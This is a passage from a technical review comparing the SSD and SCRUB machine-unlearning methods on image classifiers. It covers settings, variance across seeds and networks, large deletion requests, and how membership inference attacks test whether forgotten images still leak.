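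When the images to be forgotten were chosen at random from the training set, SCRUB came closer than SSD to the retrained model in all four cases, but only slightly in three of them. In the fourth, the plain network on CIFAR-100, accuracy on the forgotten images was 90.9% after SCRUB and 97.1% after SSD, neither of which was close to the retrained model's 69.5%.

### How much of this is tuning?

Muizz and colleagues searched for good SSD settings much more thoroughly than Safa and colleagues did. They used SSD as a baseline for their own method, which weakens the internal features that respond most strongly to the forgotten class. On each of three datasets, they tried 90 combinations of α, λ and batch size and kept the one that came closest to retraining on average over five classes. With these settings, SSD reduced forget accuracy to 0% for all 15 classes. Held-out retain accuracy averaged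 95.4% on CIFAR-10, 85.4% on CIFAR-20 and 77.2% on CIFAR-100, each within about half a percentage point of the retrained model's.

The best threshold α was 8 on CIFAR-10, 15 on CIFAR-20 and 50 on CIFAR-100. At α = 10, the value that Foster and colleagues used for ResNet-18, the CIFAR-10 model barely forgot the class. The same happened on CIFAR-20 at α = 20.

These failures begin at the ceilings of 10 and 20 on SSD's importance ratio. Muizz and colleagues averaged gradients within batches. This can raise ratios above those ceilings, but on these networks it apparently raised few of them far enough to matter.

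The ceiling is a plausible reason for SSD's poor results on CIFAR-10 in the tests by Vahedifar and colleagues, since a search restricted to thresholds of 10 or more would probably have failed there too. It also fits a result from Safa and colleagues, who used SSD on a classifier that rates Arabic hotel reviews from one to five, with α between 2 and 14 depending on the rating. SSD failed to forget the two ratings with the most reviews.

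Muizz and colleagues chose their settings using the same classes and test images they report results on, so all their methods look somewhat better than they would on new data. But SSD's settings also worked on three classes outside the search, on which the original SSD experiments had gone badly: "baby", "lamp" and household electrical devices. Forget accuracy was 0% on all three, and retain accuracy was again within about half a point of retraining.

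The search also worked without a retrained model. Muizz and colleagues tried a simpler rule that discards every setting with forget accuracy above zero, then takes the remaining one with the highest retain accuracy. It picked the same SSD settings as the original rule on all three datasets. A model owner with some labelled test images could use this rule for a real deletion request.

Published settings can do much worse on networks they weren't tuned for. In *DISCERN*, Segura-Kunsagi, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2026) tested only the loss-free version of SSD, on four networks and three datasets. They used published settings for their baselines where available, and allowed changes only to the classifier and the last stage of each network. The table gives held-out accuracies, averaged over all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and over 20 classes of CIFAR-100.

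| Network | CIFAR-10: kept classes before → after | CIFAR-10: forgotten class after | CIFAR-100: kept classes before → after | CIFAR-100: forgotten class after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.4% → 95.2% | 1.6% | 79.4% → 75.9% | 0% |
| Vision Transformer | 96.5% → 96.7% | 7.7% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 0.1% |
| Swin-T | 97.0% → 92.6% | 0% | 85.8% → 66.9% | 0% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 97.2% → 9.7% | 16.0% | 84.8% → 1.0% | 0% |

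Swin-T is a transformer that processes an image in small windows, and EfficientNetV2-S is a convolutional network. The loss-free version reduced EfficientNetV2-S to guessing on both datasets. It could also forget too little. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the Vision Transformer still recognised 84.3% of the digits it was supposed to forget. These results show that one group of settings does not work on every network. They do not show whether a new search for settings would have fixed the problem, and they provide no evidence about SCRUB.

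Muizz and colleagues tried 30 combinations of α and λ for standard SSD on a Vision Transformer they had trained on CIFAR-10, all with the same batch size, and none worked well. The best combination gave an average retain accuracy of 78.9% and a forget accuracy of 14.2%. In the worst case, removing one class reduced accuracy on the other nine to 9.6%, and SSD left another class largely unforgotten. Foster and colleagues had much better results with a Vision Transformer, but theirs had been trained on a larger set of images before CIFAR.

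Muizz and colleagues used SSD as a baseline for their new method. On ResNet-18, they tried 100 settings for their own method and 90 for SSD. On the Vision Transformer, the first version of their method barely forgot the class, so they redesigned how it scores the network's features, but they made no comparable change to SSD.

Vahedifar and colleagues applied the same selection rule to every method, but their overall ranking is misleading because it awards medals for the best result on each measure. Their version of amnesiac unlearning reduced the plain network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, the same as guessing, yet it ranked second for class deletion on that network across the three datasets, with SCRUB third. The accuracies are a better basis for comparison.

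SCRUB's poor CIFAR-100 results in the same paper probably understate what it can do. Safa and colleagues reached 0% accuracy on a CIFAR-100 class with roughly default settings, and Kurmanji and colleagues did so after tuning SCRUB for the task.

### Are the differences larger than the spread?

SCRUB's lead of about 0.3 points on Safa and colleagues' ResNet-18 comes from a single run on a single class, and is too small to establish that SCRUB preserves more accuracy. When Muizz and colleagues used SSD to remove five different CIFAR-100 classes from one network, retain accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Training the network again adds more variation. Across three seeds, Vahedifar and colleagues found a standard deviation in overall CIFAR-100 test accuracy of 0.23 points for SCRUB and 0.85 for SSD on the plain network.

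Some differences in forget accuracy are far larger than the standard deviations. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, forget accuracy was 0% for SCRUB and 92.7% for SSD, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. On the plain CIFAR-100 network, it was 8.0% for SSD and 64.3% for SCRUB, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 9.0 points. These gaps are real for the settings that Vahedifar and colleagues used, but they favour different methods, and in each case other groups have reached 0% with the method that failed here. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, the methods were only 3.3 points apart, with standard deviations of 10 and 18 points.

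Differences of a few tenths of a point in retain accuracy are also hard to interpret once a method has reached 0% forget accuracy, because a trivial edit can match either method. Muizz and colleagues disabled only the output for the forgotten class, then added up how far the retain and forget accuracies were from the retrained model's. The total was 0.09 points on CIFAR-10, 0.25 on CIFAR-20 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.29, 0.27 and 0.50 for SSD with its best settings.

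These tests therefore don't show either method to be better on accuracy. Both can remove a whole class with little loss of accuracy on the others, but both can also leave most of the class intact when their settings don't suit the dataset or network.

### Speed

Safa and colleagues found that SSD was 2.5 times as fast as SCRUB on ResNet-18 and 3.7 times as fast on the Vision Transformer. Vahedifar and colleagues found almost no difference in speed on the plain network, where both methods took between five and seven seconds. But they ran three experiments at once on the same graphics card, and they warn against using their timings to rank the faster methods. SCRUB may also have had less data to process, because their experiments assume that only a small part of the retained data is available when a request arrives.

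SSD's speed depends heavily on whether the owner has already stored the importance scores for the full training set. Muizz and colleagues' timings imply that removing a CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18 took about 2 seconds with stored scores and about 20 without them. On the Vision Transformer, a request took 1,373 seconds, including 1,248 to compute the scores. An owner who expects several requests could compute the scores once and reuse them, while SCRUB offers no similar time saving. SSD is therefore likely to be faster, especially for repeated requests, if suitable settings are already known.

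## How results change with settings, random seeds and the size of the request

Settings that make a network forget one class cleanly can fail on another class. Results also depend on which trained network the method starts from and on how much of the training data it has to remove.

### Fixed settings fail in opposite directions

Foster and colleagues used α = 10 and λ = 1 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR. These settings worked well for removing the "rocket" and "mushroom" classes. But when SSD removed the "baby" class from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the other 99 classes fell from 76.38% to 44.05%. With α = 20, it fell only to 72.98%.

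By contrast, the Vision Transformer forgot too little with its fixed settings. After SSD, it still recognised 36.89% of lamps and 53.53% of the images in CIFAR-20's class of household electrical devices.

The result at α = 20 helps to show which weights caused the damage in the ResNet-18. If λ stayed at 1, both runs shrink by the same amount any weight that is more than 20 times as important for images of babies as for the whole dataset. They differ only in the weights with ratios between 10 and 20, which lose 90% to 95% of their size at α = 10 and none at α = 20. Leaving those weights unchanged recovered 29 of the 32 lost points.

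SSD can select weights that other classes need. Suppose a weight is equally important to $k$ of the 100 classes, including the forgotten one, and irrelevant to the rest. The ratio of its importance to the forgotten class to its importance to the whole dataset is then $100/k$, so at α = 10, SSD selects the weight even if nine classes share it. For example, CIFAR-100 has five classes of people (baby, boy, girl, man and woman), and a weight that responds to people in general might be equally important to all five. If SSD were forgetting one of these classes, the weight's ratio would be 20, so SSD would cut it by 95% at α = 10 and leave it unchanged at α = 20.

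Harm to those four classes can explain only part of the loss. They are about 4% of the kept classes, so getting all their images wrong would lower retain accuracy by about four points at most. Much of the damage must come from weights that matter a little to many classes. If a weight is 5% as important to every other class as it is to babies, its ratio is about 17, and SSD nearly removes it at α = 10. Losing thousands of such weights could affect every class, even though losing one may do little harm.

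The same arithmetic may explain why SSD can forget too little. At α = 5, SSD does not select a weight that 20 or more classes share equally. If the network recognises lamps mainly through widely shared features, SSD leaves most of the weights needed to recognise them unchanged.

Electrical devices add another difficulty, because the class combines clocks, keyboards, lamps, telephones and televisions. A weight might matter to keyboards but to none of the other devices. Averaging over the whole class cuts its importance to a fifth, so at α = 5 SSD selects it only if at most two kinds of object outside the class use it equally. If only keyboards were to be forgotten, SSD would still select the weight with up to 18 other kinds using it equally. These examples use the published formula, so the ratios in the original code will differ.

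SSD has no later step to repair the damage, because repair would require training on the retain set, which SSD lets the owner delete. An owner who has kept a copy of the original network can try a higher threshold on it, which takes little compute because the importance scores stay the same. But discovering the damage requires labelled images of the kept classes.

Foster and colleagues acknowledge that finding good settings is a practical limitation. They note, however, that the values they used for each setting lie within one order of magnitude, from 5 to 50 for α and from 0.1 to 1 for λ, even though their two networks differ greatly in size and design. They suggest that future work could estimate good settings from the network's losses on the forget set.

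Later results partly support this reply. The thresholds that Muizz and colleagues found best for ResNet-18 (8, 15 and 50) lie in the same range, and with them SSD made the network forget babies, lamps and electrical devices completely, with little loss of accuracy on the other classes. But the range is too wide to help much in choosing a value. It includes both 10 and 20, and when the class to forget was babies, retain accuracy differed by 29 points between those two thresholds.

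Results can vary even within one dataset, depending on which images are forgotten. When Foster and colleagues removed 100 random CIFAR-10 images from ResNet-18, retain accuracy after SSD averaged 88.7%, compared with 90.7% for the unaltered network. SSD's retain accuracy had a spread of 3.4 points between runs, while no other method had a spread above half a point. SSD started from the same network with the same settings each time, so the choice of images probably caused most of the variation.

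### SCRUB is sensitive to when training stops

SCRUB has more settings than SSD, but two of them, the weights on the distillation and cross-entropy terms, had little effect when Kurmanji and colleagues varied them. This is plausible, given how much the two terms overlap.

The stopping point seems to matter more. The loss oscillates, so the final accuracies depend on where in the cycle of max-steps and min-steps training ends. Kurmanji and colleagues report that SCRUB can stop before the model has forgotten enough.

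SCRUB's min-steps don't always repair the damage to the retained classes. In *Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (2023), its retain accuracy dipped and then recovered on CIFAR-10, but did not recover fully on CIFAR-100.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, show how much SCRUB's results depend on the images to be forgotten. They gave each training image a memorisation score, which is the chance that a network classifies the image correctly when trained on it, minus the chance when trained without it. A typical picture of a cat scores near 0, because a network trained on other cat pictures can still classify it correctly. A mislabelled or very unusual picture can score near 1.

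They then built three forget sets of 3,000 images each, using the images with the lowest scores, the scores nearest 0.5 and the highest scores. The table gives accuracy on these forgotten training images, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a deeper ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over three runs.

| Forget set | CIFAR-10: SCRUB | CIFAR-10: retrained | CIFAR-100: SCRUB | CIFAR-100: retrained |
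|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least memorised | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 99.7% ± 0.3 | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 99.9% ± 0.1 |
| Medium | 69.4% ± 18.5 | 73.6% ± 3.5 | 74.5% ± 9.4 | 52.6% ± 4.2 |
| Most memorised | 44.2% ± 12.0 | 23.4% ± 5.8 | 40.9% ± 20.7 | 2.6% ± 0.7 |

On the medium CIFAR-10 set, SCRUB's average was close to the retrained model's, but its runs varied a lot. The 18.5-point confidence interval somewhat exaggerates this variation, because intervals from three runs are very wide. If Zhao and colleagues used the usual formula, the interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. SCRUB still came closer to retraining on this set than the seven other methods they tested, measured by a score that combines accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets.

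SCRUB forgot too little on the most memorised images in both datasets. Zhao and colleagues tuned each method to match the retrained model as closely as possible, so an owner without a retrained model might get worse results.

The results show that SCRUB can vary from run to run, but they don't measure how much it varies when it removes a whole class, because these forget sets are not whole classes.

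Zhao and colleagues also tested forget sets that were more or less entangled with the retain set. They measured entanglement in the network's last layer before the classifier, dividing the spread within the two sets by the distance between them. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB's combined score (where 1 means a perfect match with retraining) fell only from 0.944 for the least entangled set to 0.920 for the most entangled, while the score for training on random wrong labels fell from 0.767 to 0.443. On CIFAR-100, the model treated with SCRUB still classified 91.0% of images in the most entangled forget set correctly, compared with 69.8% for the retrained model. A class like "baby", which has several close neighbours, could therefore be difficult for SCRUB as well as for SSD, although these experiments did not test such a class.

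### One trained network is a poor sample

Training a network twice with the same recipe but different random seeds gives different weights, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the images. Most tests of unlearning use one trained network and repeat only the unlearning. Lanyon and colleagues tested whether one network is enough. They trained 75 ResNet-18s from different seeds and applied each unlearning method ten times to every network. They did this for five classes of CIFAR-100 and five of CIFAR-20, but did not include SCRUB.

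If a test uses $I$ trained networks and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of its average result is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance between networks and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance between runs on the same network. More runs reduce only the second term. With one network, the first term stays the same size however many times the test is repeated.

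For SSD, the first term is large. The table gives standard deviations of held-out retain accuracy, calculated from variances averaged over the ten classes. The last column gives the average number of networks needed to estimate retain accuracy to within about one point.

| Method | Between networks | Between runs on one network | Networks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 11.0 points | 6.4 points | 494 |
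| SSD, per-image importance | 9.6 points | 0 | 358 |
| Loss-free SSD, original code | 3.3 points | 0.6 points | 43 |
| Loss-free SSD, per-image importance | 0.2 points | 0 | 1 |
| Bad-T | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 1 |

With the original code, the average of ten SSD runs on one network would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Using one run on each of ten networks would reduce this to about 4 points. The second test would take far longer, because training a network took about 16 minutes on average and SSD took seconds.

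Runs on the same network differ because of how the original code shuffles the images, and the table shows that these differences can be large. The per-image version always gives the same output for a given network, but its results vary widely between networks. Repeating it on one network would not reveal that variation.

SSD's sharp threshold is a likely cause of the variation, because a small difference between two networks can determine whether a weight keeps its full size or loses 90% of it. The variation was much greater for some classes than for others, which fits Foster and colleagues' results for the baby and rocket classes.

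The loss-free version with per-image importance had retain and forget accuracies that varied very little between networks on whole classes, so dampening can be stable. On subclasses, however, its forget accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.6 points across networks.

This variation matters most to people choosing a method from published results. An owner with one network can test the edited copy directly and doesn't need to know how SSD would do on 74 others. But settings tuned on a different network may not work on theirs, even if the architecture and dataset are the same.

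### Network size

Alon and Dar found that forgetting usually works better in larger networks. They narrowed the layers of ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and a simple three-layer network, taking the ResNets down to 2% of their standard width. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. The forget sets contained 200 to 1,000 images from 2 to 20 classes. They tuned SCRUB and four other methods separately at each width, since settings chosen for a standard network might perform badly on a narrow one.

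Small networks, which misclassified over 10% of their training images, changed less during unlearning than large ones. Some small networks still resisted membership attacks well, but mainly because they had memorised little to begin with. A good score after unlearning can therefore reflect the original network rather than the method, so the change in score is more informative.

Alon and Dar did not test SSD. Foster and colleagues used a lower threshold to forget whole classes on the Vision Transformer than on the much smaller ResNet-18, but those networks also differ in design, so this is weak evidence about the effect of network size alone.

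### Removing a third or half of the classes

Most class-forgetting tests remove one class at a time. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) removed 60 classes (30%) and 100 classes (50%) from a ResNet-50 trained on Tiny ImageNet. They compared SCRUB with several other methods, but not with SSD.

| Classes removed | Method | Kept classes, training images | Kept classes, held-out images | Removed classes, held-out images |
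|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Retraining | 92.7% | 59.3% | 0% |
| 30% | SCRUB | 75.3% | 58.6% | 0% |
| 30% | Fine-tuning | 88.1% | 57.7% | 0% |
| 50% | Retraining | 94.8% | 60.8% | 0% |
| 50% | SCRUB | 81.4% | 63.8% | 0% |
| 50% | Fine-tuning | 90.2% | 62.7% | 0% |

In Tran and Woo's table, the figures around 60% are in columns labelled as training images of the removed classes. A model retrained without those classes could not classify 59% of those images correctly, so the figures must be for held-out images of the kept classes.

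On held-out images of the kept classes, SCRUB's accuracy was less than a point below retraining in one case and three points above it in the other. Tran and Woo conclude that SCRUB performed poorly, because their overall score averages the gaps from retraining and SCRUB had a large gap on the retained training images. The network seems to have lost much of what it had memorised about individual training images while keeping its ability to classify new ones. For most uses, held-out accuracy matters more than accuracy on the training images.

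These results still give little reason to use SCRUB for such large requests, because ordinary fine-tuning on the kept classes also made the model forget the requested classes completely, with similar held-out accuracy. Tran and Woo fine-tuned for 100 epochs and retrained for 400, so even this simple method saved only about three-quarters of the training.

SCRUB did worse when the forget set was a random 30% or 50% of the images. It still classified 64.2% and 63.2% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 47.0% and 42.9% for the retrained models. Removing many whole classes was therefore easier than removing the same share of images from every class.

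SCRUB's schedule would also need adjusting for a large request. In Kurmanji and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a max-step made 8 updates and a min-step about 282. With the same batch sizes and half of Tiny ImageNet to forget, a max-step would make 98 updates and a min-step 391, so the push away from the teacher would be much stronger relative to the repair.

SSD's usual settings don't work for large requests because the importance ratio has a ceiling. If the forget set is half of the data, the ratio can't exceed 2, so a threshold α of 5 or 10 selects no weights. Lowering α isn't enough, because with λ = 1 a weight at the maximum ratio loses only half its size. For a 30% request, the maximum ratio is 3.3 and the maximum loss is 70%. An owner would have to lower λ as well, or remove the classes one at a time and risk accumulating damage. The batched scores in the original code can exceed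 these limits, but Foster and colleagues leave large forget sets to future work and note that experiments typically remove no more than 5% to 10% of the data.

### Tuning without a retrained model

Many of the published settings come from comparisons with a retrained model, which the owner of a model wouldn't have in practice. When the request is to forget a whole class, the owner knows that forget accuracy should be 0%, and Muizz and colleagues showed that the owner can then search for good SSD settings using only labelled test images.

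SSD's rule makes such a search fairly simple. If λ stays fixed, lowering α only adds weights to the selection and doesn't change how much the already selected weights shrink. An owner could start with a high α and lower it until forget accuracy reaches zero. For a class like "baby", starting high is safer because the first attempts change few weights. The owner should also watch retain accuracy, since some networks may lose a lot of it before they forget the class.

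An owner can tune SCRUB with the same score that Alon and Dar use to choose a stopping point:

$$S=(1-u)\,G+u\,\max(0,\;E_{\text{after}}-E_{\text{before}})$$

A lower score is better. $E_{\text{before}}$ and $E_{\text{after}}$ are the error rates on validation images before and after unlearning, and $u$ sets the weight given to preserving accuracy. When the goal is privacy, $G$ is the gap in average loss between the forgotten images and validation images of the same classes. When the goal is to remove a bias, $G$ is minus the error rate on the forget set, so more errors on that set give a better score.

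Only the second version is suitable for removing a whole class. A network that recognises rockets equally well in training and validation images would get a perfect privacy score without having forgotten rockets. The validation error should also cover only the kept classes, because otherwise forgetting the removed class would worsen the score.

Subclasses are harder, because the owner could not have known from the original network's accuracy to aim for about 11% on rockets but 91% on the sea. The owner could compromise by retraining once for a similar request and reusing the settings. But Foster and colleagues did much the same when they tuned SSD on rockets and vehicles 2, and those settings failed on babies.

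Zhao and colleagues propose a way to predict which requests will be difficult. They record the probability that the network assigns to each image's correct label during training, and average it over all epochs. Images with low averages tend to be highly memorised. The rank correlation between the average and memorisation is −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100. Computing the averages took 17% and 8% as long as retraining, respectively. They don't provide a target accuracy, but an owner can use them to identify requests where SCRUB may not forget enough and retraining may be worth the extra time.

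## What membership inference attacks show

The simple membership inference attacks in the two original papers found little trace of a whole class after SSD or SCRUB was used to forget it. Stronger attacks find more, and most of them target SCRUB.

### How forgetting too much gives a deletion away

Unlearning can fail by leaving a trace of the deleted data, but it can also go too far and draw attention to the deletion. The second failure is called the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

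Foster and colleagues give the example of a Boeing labelled as a mushroom, which comes from the inventors of Bad-T. "Mushroom" is further from the truth than the name of another aircraft, so a method that rewards errors may count it as better forgetting, even though such an odd answer reveals the deletion.

Low confidence can have the same effect. After Bad-T removed the sea subclass from a ResNet-18, the network still assigned the correct broad label to 75% of sea images, but the attack that Foster and colleagues used classified none of the forgotten sea images as training data, compared with 52% for the retrained model. A network that classifies images correctly but with so little confidence has probably been altered.

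### Simple attacks on SCRUB

The table gives the accuracy of the loss-based attacker that Kurmanji and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, where 50% is the ideal.

| Forget set | Network | Unaltered | Retrained | SCRUB | SCRUB with rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class | ResNet-18 | 71.10% | 49.33% | 52.20% | 52.20% |
| 100 images of the class | ResNet-18 | 65.33% | 54.00% | 78.00% | 58.67% |
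| Whole class | All-CNN | 66.50% | 55.00% | 52.00% | 52.00% |
| 100 images of the class | All-CNN | 71.40% | 48.73% | 54.30% | 54.30% |

When SCRUB removed the whole class, the attacker did little better than chance. But when it removed 100 images from the ResNet-18, the attacker's accuracy rose to 78%, almost 13 points higher than on the unaltered network, so SCRUB had made those images easier to detect. Rewinding to an earlier saved version of the student mostly fixed this.

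Rewinding changed the result in only one of the four cases, and it matters mainly for partial-class forgetting. If SCRUB makes the network forget every dog image, the network also gets new dogs wrong, so a forget accuracy of 0% looks normal. If it forgets only 100 dog images, the network still has thousands of others to learn from and recognises most new dogs, so a very high loss on those 100 stands out.

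Kurmanji and colleagues also varied the number of forgotten images from 100 to 200 and found rewinding most useful for the smallest sets. They explain that when less of the class is forgotten, the network generalises better to the rest. This fits the difference between forgetting part of a class and forgetting all of it, but it can hardly explain a difference between 100 and 200 images, because at least 95% of the class remains in either case.

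When the forget set is a whole class, this attack can miss signs that the class was removed, because it compares forgotten images with unseen images of the same class. If a network classified every dog as a mushroom, it would have a high loss on both groups, and the attacker could only guess. The score of 52.20% therefore suggests that SCRUB's network doesn't treat the dogs it trained on differently from unseen dogs, but an observer might still notice that somebody had removed dogs.

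Vahedifar and colleagues got less favourable results from a simple attack with the same 50% target. When SCRUB removed a CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18, forget accuracy fell to 0%, but the attack score fell only from 57.1% to 55.5%, compared with 50.2% for the retrained model. On CIFAR-100, where neither method fully removed the class, the scores were 67.3% for SCRUB, 59.0% for SSD and 48.9% for the retrained model. SSD's score had a standard deviation of 14 points, so the gap between the two methods is not reliable.

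### Simple attacks on SSD

Foster and colleagues report the share of forgotten images that the attacker judges to be training data. This share should match the retrained model's, so it can be too high or too low.

| Removed | Network | Unaltered | SSD | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket (CIFAR-100) | ResNet-18 | 93.40% | 2.20% | 1.04% |
| Rocket (CIFAR-100) | Vision Transformer | 94.40% | 1.80% | 3.23% |
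| Mushroom (CIFAR-100) | ResNet-18 | 95.20% | 0.20% | 0.22% |
| Mushroom (CIFAR-100) | Vision Transformer | 92.80% | 3.80% | 0.70% |
| Vehicles 2 (CIFAR-20) | ResNet-18 | 82.56% | 6.68% | 13.54% |
| Vehicles 2 (CIFAR-20) | Vision Transformer | 84.04% | 7.04% | 22.96% |
| Vegetables (CIFAR-20) | ResNet-18 | 89.52% | 16.96% | 9.74% |
| Vegetables (CIFAR-20) | Vision Transformer | 91.32% | 1.88% | 4.41% |
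| One person (faces) | ResNet-18 | 34.38% | 1.11% | 0.00% |
| Sea subclass (CIFAR-20) | ResNet-18 | 90.80% | 21.80% | 52.09% |
| Sea subclass (CIFAR-20) | Vision Transformer | 88.40% | 82.20% | 65.96% |

SSD lowered the score substantially in all nine whole-class cases. The score ended above the retrained model's in four cases and below it in five, so SSD shows no consistent tendency to forget too much or too little. The largest whole-class gap is for vehicles 2 on the Vision Transformer. After SSD, the attack classified about 176 of that class's 2,500 training images as training data, compared with about 574 after retraining. By Foster and colleagues' own standard, SSD forgot too much in that case and too little for vegetables on ResNet-18.

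SSD's attack score can be too low or too high depending on the network. For the sea subclass, it was 30 points too low on ResNet-18 and 16 points too high on the Vision Transformer. In a side-by-side test from 2026, covered in the next section, the scores were 4.9% for SSD, 40.2% for SCRUB and 26.3% for the retrained model.

### A separate attacker for every image

The simple attacks apply one rule to all images, although some images are much easier to recognise than others. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, makes a separate rule for each image. Kurmanji and colleagues adapted it to unlearning. Their version works like this:

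1. The attacker trains many networks, called shadow models, on random halves of the data. Each image is therefore in the training set of about half of them.
2. The attacker runs the unlearning method on the shadow models with many different forget sets.
3. For one image, the attacker collects the confidence in the correct label from shadow models that forgot the image, and separately from shadow models that never saw it.
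4. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group.
5. The attacker measures the target network's confidence on the image and checks which curve makes that value more likely.

A confidence $p$ is first rescaled to $c = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out the values near 0 and 1 so that bell curves fit them better. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{\mathcal N(c;\,\mu_{\text{forgotten}},\,\sigma^2_{\text{forgotten}})}{\mathcal N(c;\,\mu_{\text{unseen}},\,\sigma^2_{\text{unseen}})}$$

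where $\mathcal N$ is the height of the bell curve with the given mean and variance. A ratio above 1 means the attacker guesses "forgotten".

Suppose an odd picture of a dog averages 1 on this scale in networks that forgot it and −1 in networks that never saw it, while a typical picture averages 5 and 3 respectively. All four curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target network gives the odd picture a value of 1.5, the ratio is about 20, strong evidence that the network forgot it. An attacker who uses a cutoff of 0 for the odd picture and 4 for the typical one is right 84% of the time. With the best single cutoff for both, the attacker is right only about 67% of the time.

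### What this attack finds after SCRUB

Kurmanji and colleagues ran the attack on ResNet-18 after removing 200 images of one CIFAR-10 class, using 256 shadow models. SCRUB resisted it better than the other methods they tested, particularly when they allowed the attacker very few false alarms. This comparison doesn't show that SCRUB is safe. They also replaced rewinding with a filter that kept only runs where the error on the forget set was close to the error on held-out images of the class. An owner who runs SCRUB once might get a result that this filter would have discarded.

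Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, examined the same task in more detail. Two of them, Jamie Hayes and Eleni Triantafillou, had also worked on SCRUB. The team trained 256 ResNet-18s on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per network, each containing 200 images of class 5. This gave 10,240 altered networks per method, half of which served as shadow models and half as targets. For every image in the class, the attacker had 128 shadow models that had forgotten it and 128 that had never seen it.

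Before unlearning, the simple attack and the per-image attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After SCRUB, the simple attack's accuracy fell below 55%. The per-image attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the simple attack's, so its accuracy was no more than about 65%. SCRUB therefore appears to remove over 80% of the attacker's original advantage when measured with the simple attack, but possibly only about half when measured with the per-image attack. Hayes and colleagues call this a false sense of privacy. SCRUB was still one of the two best methods they tested, which agrees with Kurmanji and colleagues' ranking.

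Results also vary widely between individual images, which the average does not show. SCRUB made most forgotten images harder to identify as training data but made some easier. Across 100 networks that had forgotten one image, the attacker estimated an average probability of more than 90% that the image had been in the training data. The attacker still guessed wrong on ten of these networks, although all 100 differed only in the random order of the training batches. Whether SCRUB protects a person's photograph can therefore depend on chance.

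SCRUB can also expose people who never asked for deletion. Hayes and colleagues found that it made over half of the retained images easier to identify as training data, probably because the min-steps train on these images again, which increases overfitting. SSD avoids this cause because it does no further training, but Hayes and colleagues didn't test SSD.

Deciding when to stop is part of the difficulty. SCRUB's stopping rule uses average accuracy, but images are forgotten at different rates. Hayes and colleagues show what can happen when unlearning continues too long. They used ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data to make a language model forget random strings of characters it had memorised. After two passes, the attacker had trouble identifying the strings. By the tenth, the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning, because the Streisand effect had appeared again and the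 model now assigned the strings conspicuously low probabilities.

Even the per-image attack can miss a leak, so a low score doesn't prove privacy. The attack assumes that confidences follow bell curves, but unlearning can produce confidences that don't. On one CIFAR-10 image, the standard version was right 50.1% of the time, while a version with more flexible curves was right 55.6% of the time.

More recent work also finds leaks after partial forgetting. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with SCRUB and others at forgetting a random tenth of the training images. It measures the attack by its AUC, the chance that the attacker ranks a forgotten image above an unseen one. The paper's own method had the lowest AUC, 0.749, where guessing would give 0.5. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) considers an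 attacker who compares the network's predictions before and after unlearning to distinguish retained, forgotten and unseen images.

### Attacks that look for the missing class

These per-image attacks mostly deal with forget sets that leave part of the class in the training data. To detect the removal of a whole class, an attacker can look at which wrong labels the network gives. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) bases an attack on this idea. A ResNet-18 retrained without automobile images tends to label them as trucks, so the attack checks whether the unlearned network does the same.

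The test trains a small classifier for each kept class. The one for trucks uses only the network's truck score to distinguish trucks from other kept classes. The test then measures the share of automobiles, the forgotten class, that this classifier accepts as trucks. The nearest neighbour is the kept class whose classifier accepts the most automobiles when the network has been retrained without them. For that class, the unlearned network should produce a share similar to the retrained network's.

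| Class removed from ResNet-18 | Nearest kept class | Retrained | SCRUB | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 (MNIST) | 3 | 74.6% | 8.1% | 58.7% |
| Automobile (CIFAR-10) | Truck | 90.1% | 9.7% | 76.7% |
| Beaver (CIFAR-100) | Shrew | 74.9% | 7.5% | 56.8% |

SCRUB does very badly here. Much as in the Boeing example, the network no longer labels automobiles as automobiles, but it doesn't give them a high score for truck either. The main experiments used three retrained networks for reference, but one was enough for a useful attack, and the attacker could build that network without the original training data.

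The attack shows that an observer could tell SCRUB's network from a retrained one, but not that the network still holds information about particular automobile pictures. SCRUB may also have been poorly tuned, since its accuracy on the kept CIFAR-10 classes averaged 91.1%, compared with 94.7% for the original network. The comparison also favours the method Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose, which trains the network to spread its predictions over similar classes.

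They also ran a version of LiRA on whole-class forgetting, and SCRUB scored 71.9%, where 50% is ideal. This was the best result among the existing methods, even though SCRUB was among the worst on the nearest-class attack. The results probably differ because the two attacks use different parts of the output. A network can have a normal, near-zero confidence in "automobile" but an abnormal score for "truck". The 71.9% is only a rough estimate, because the attacker had three unlearned and three retrained shadow models.

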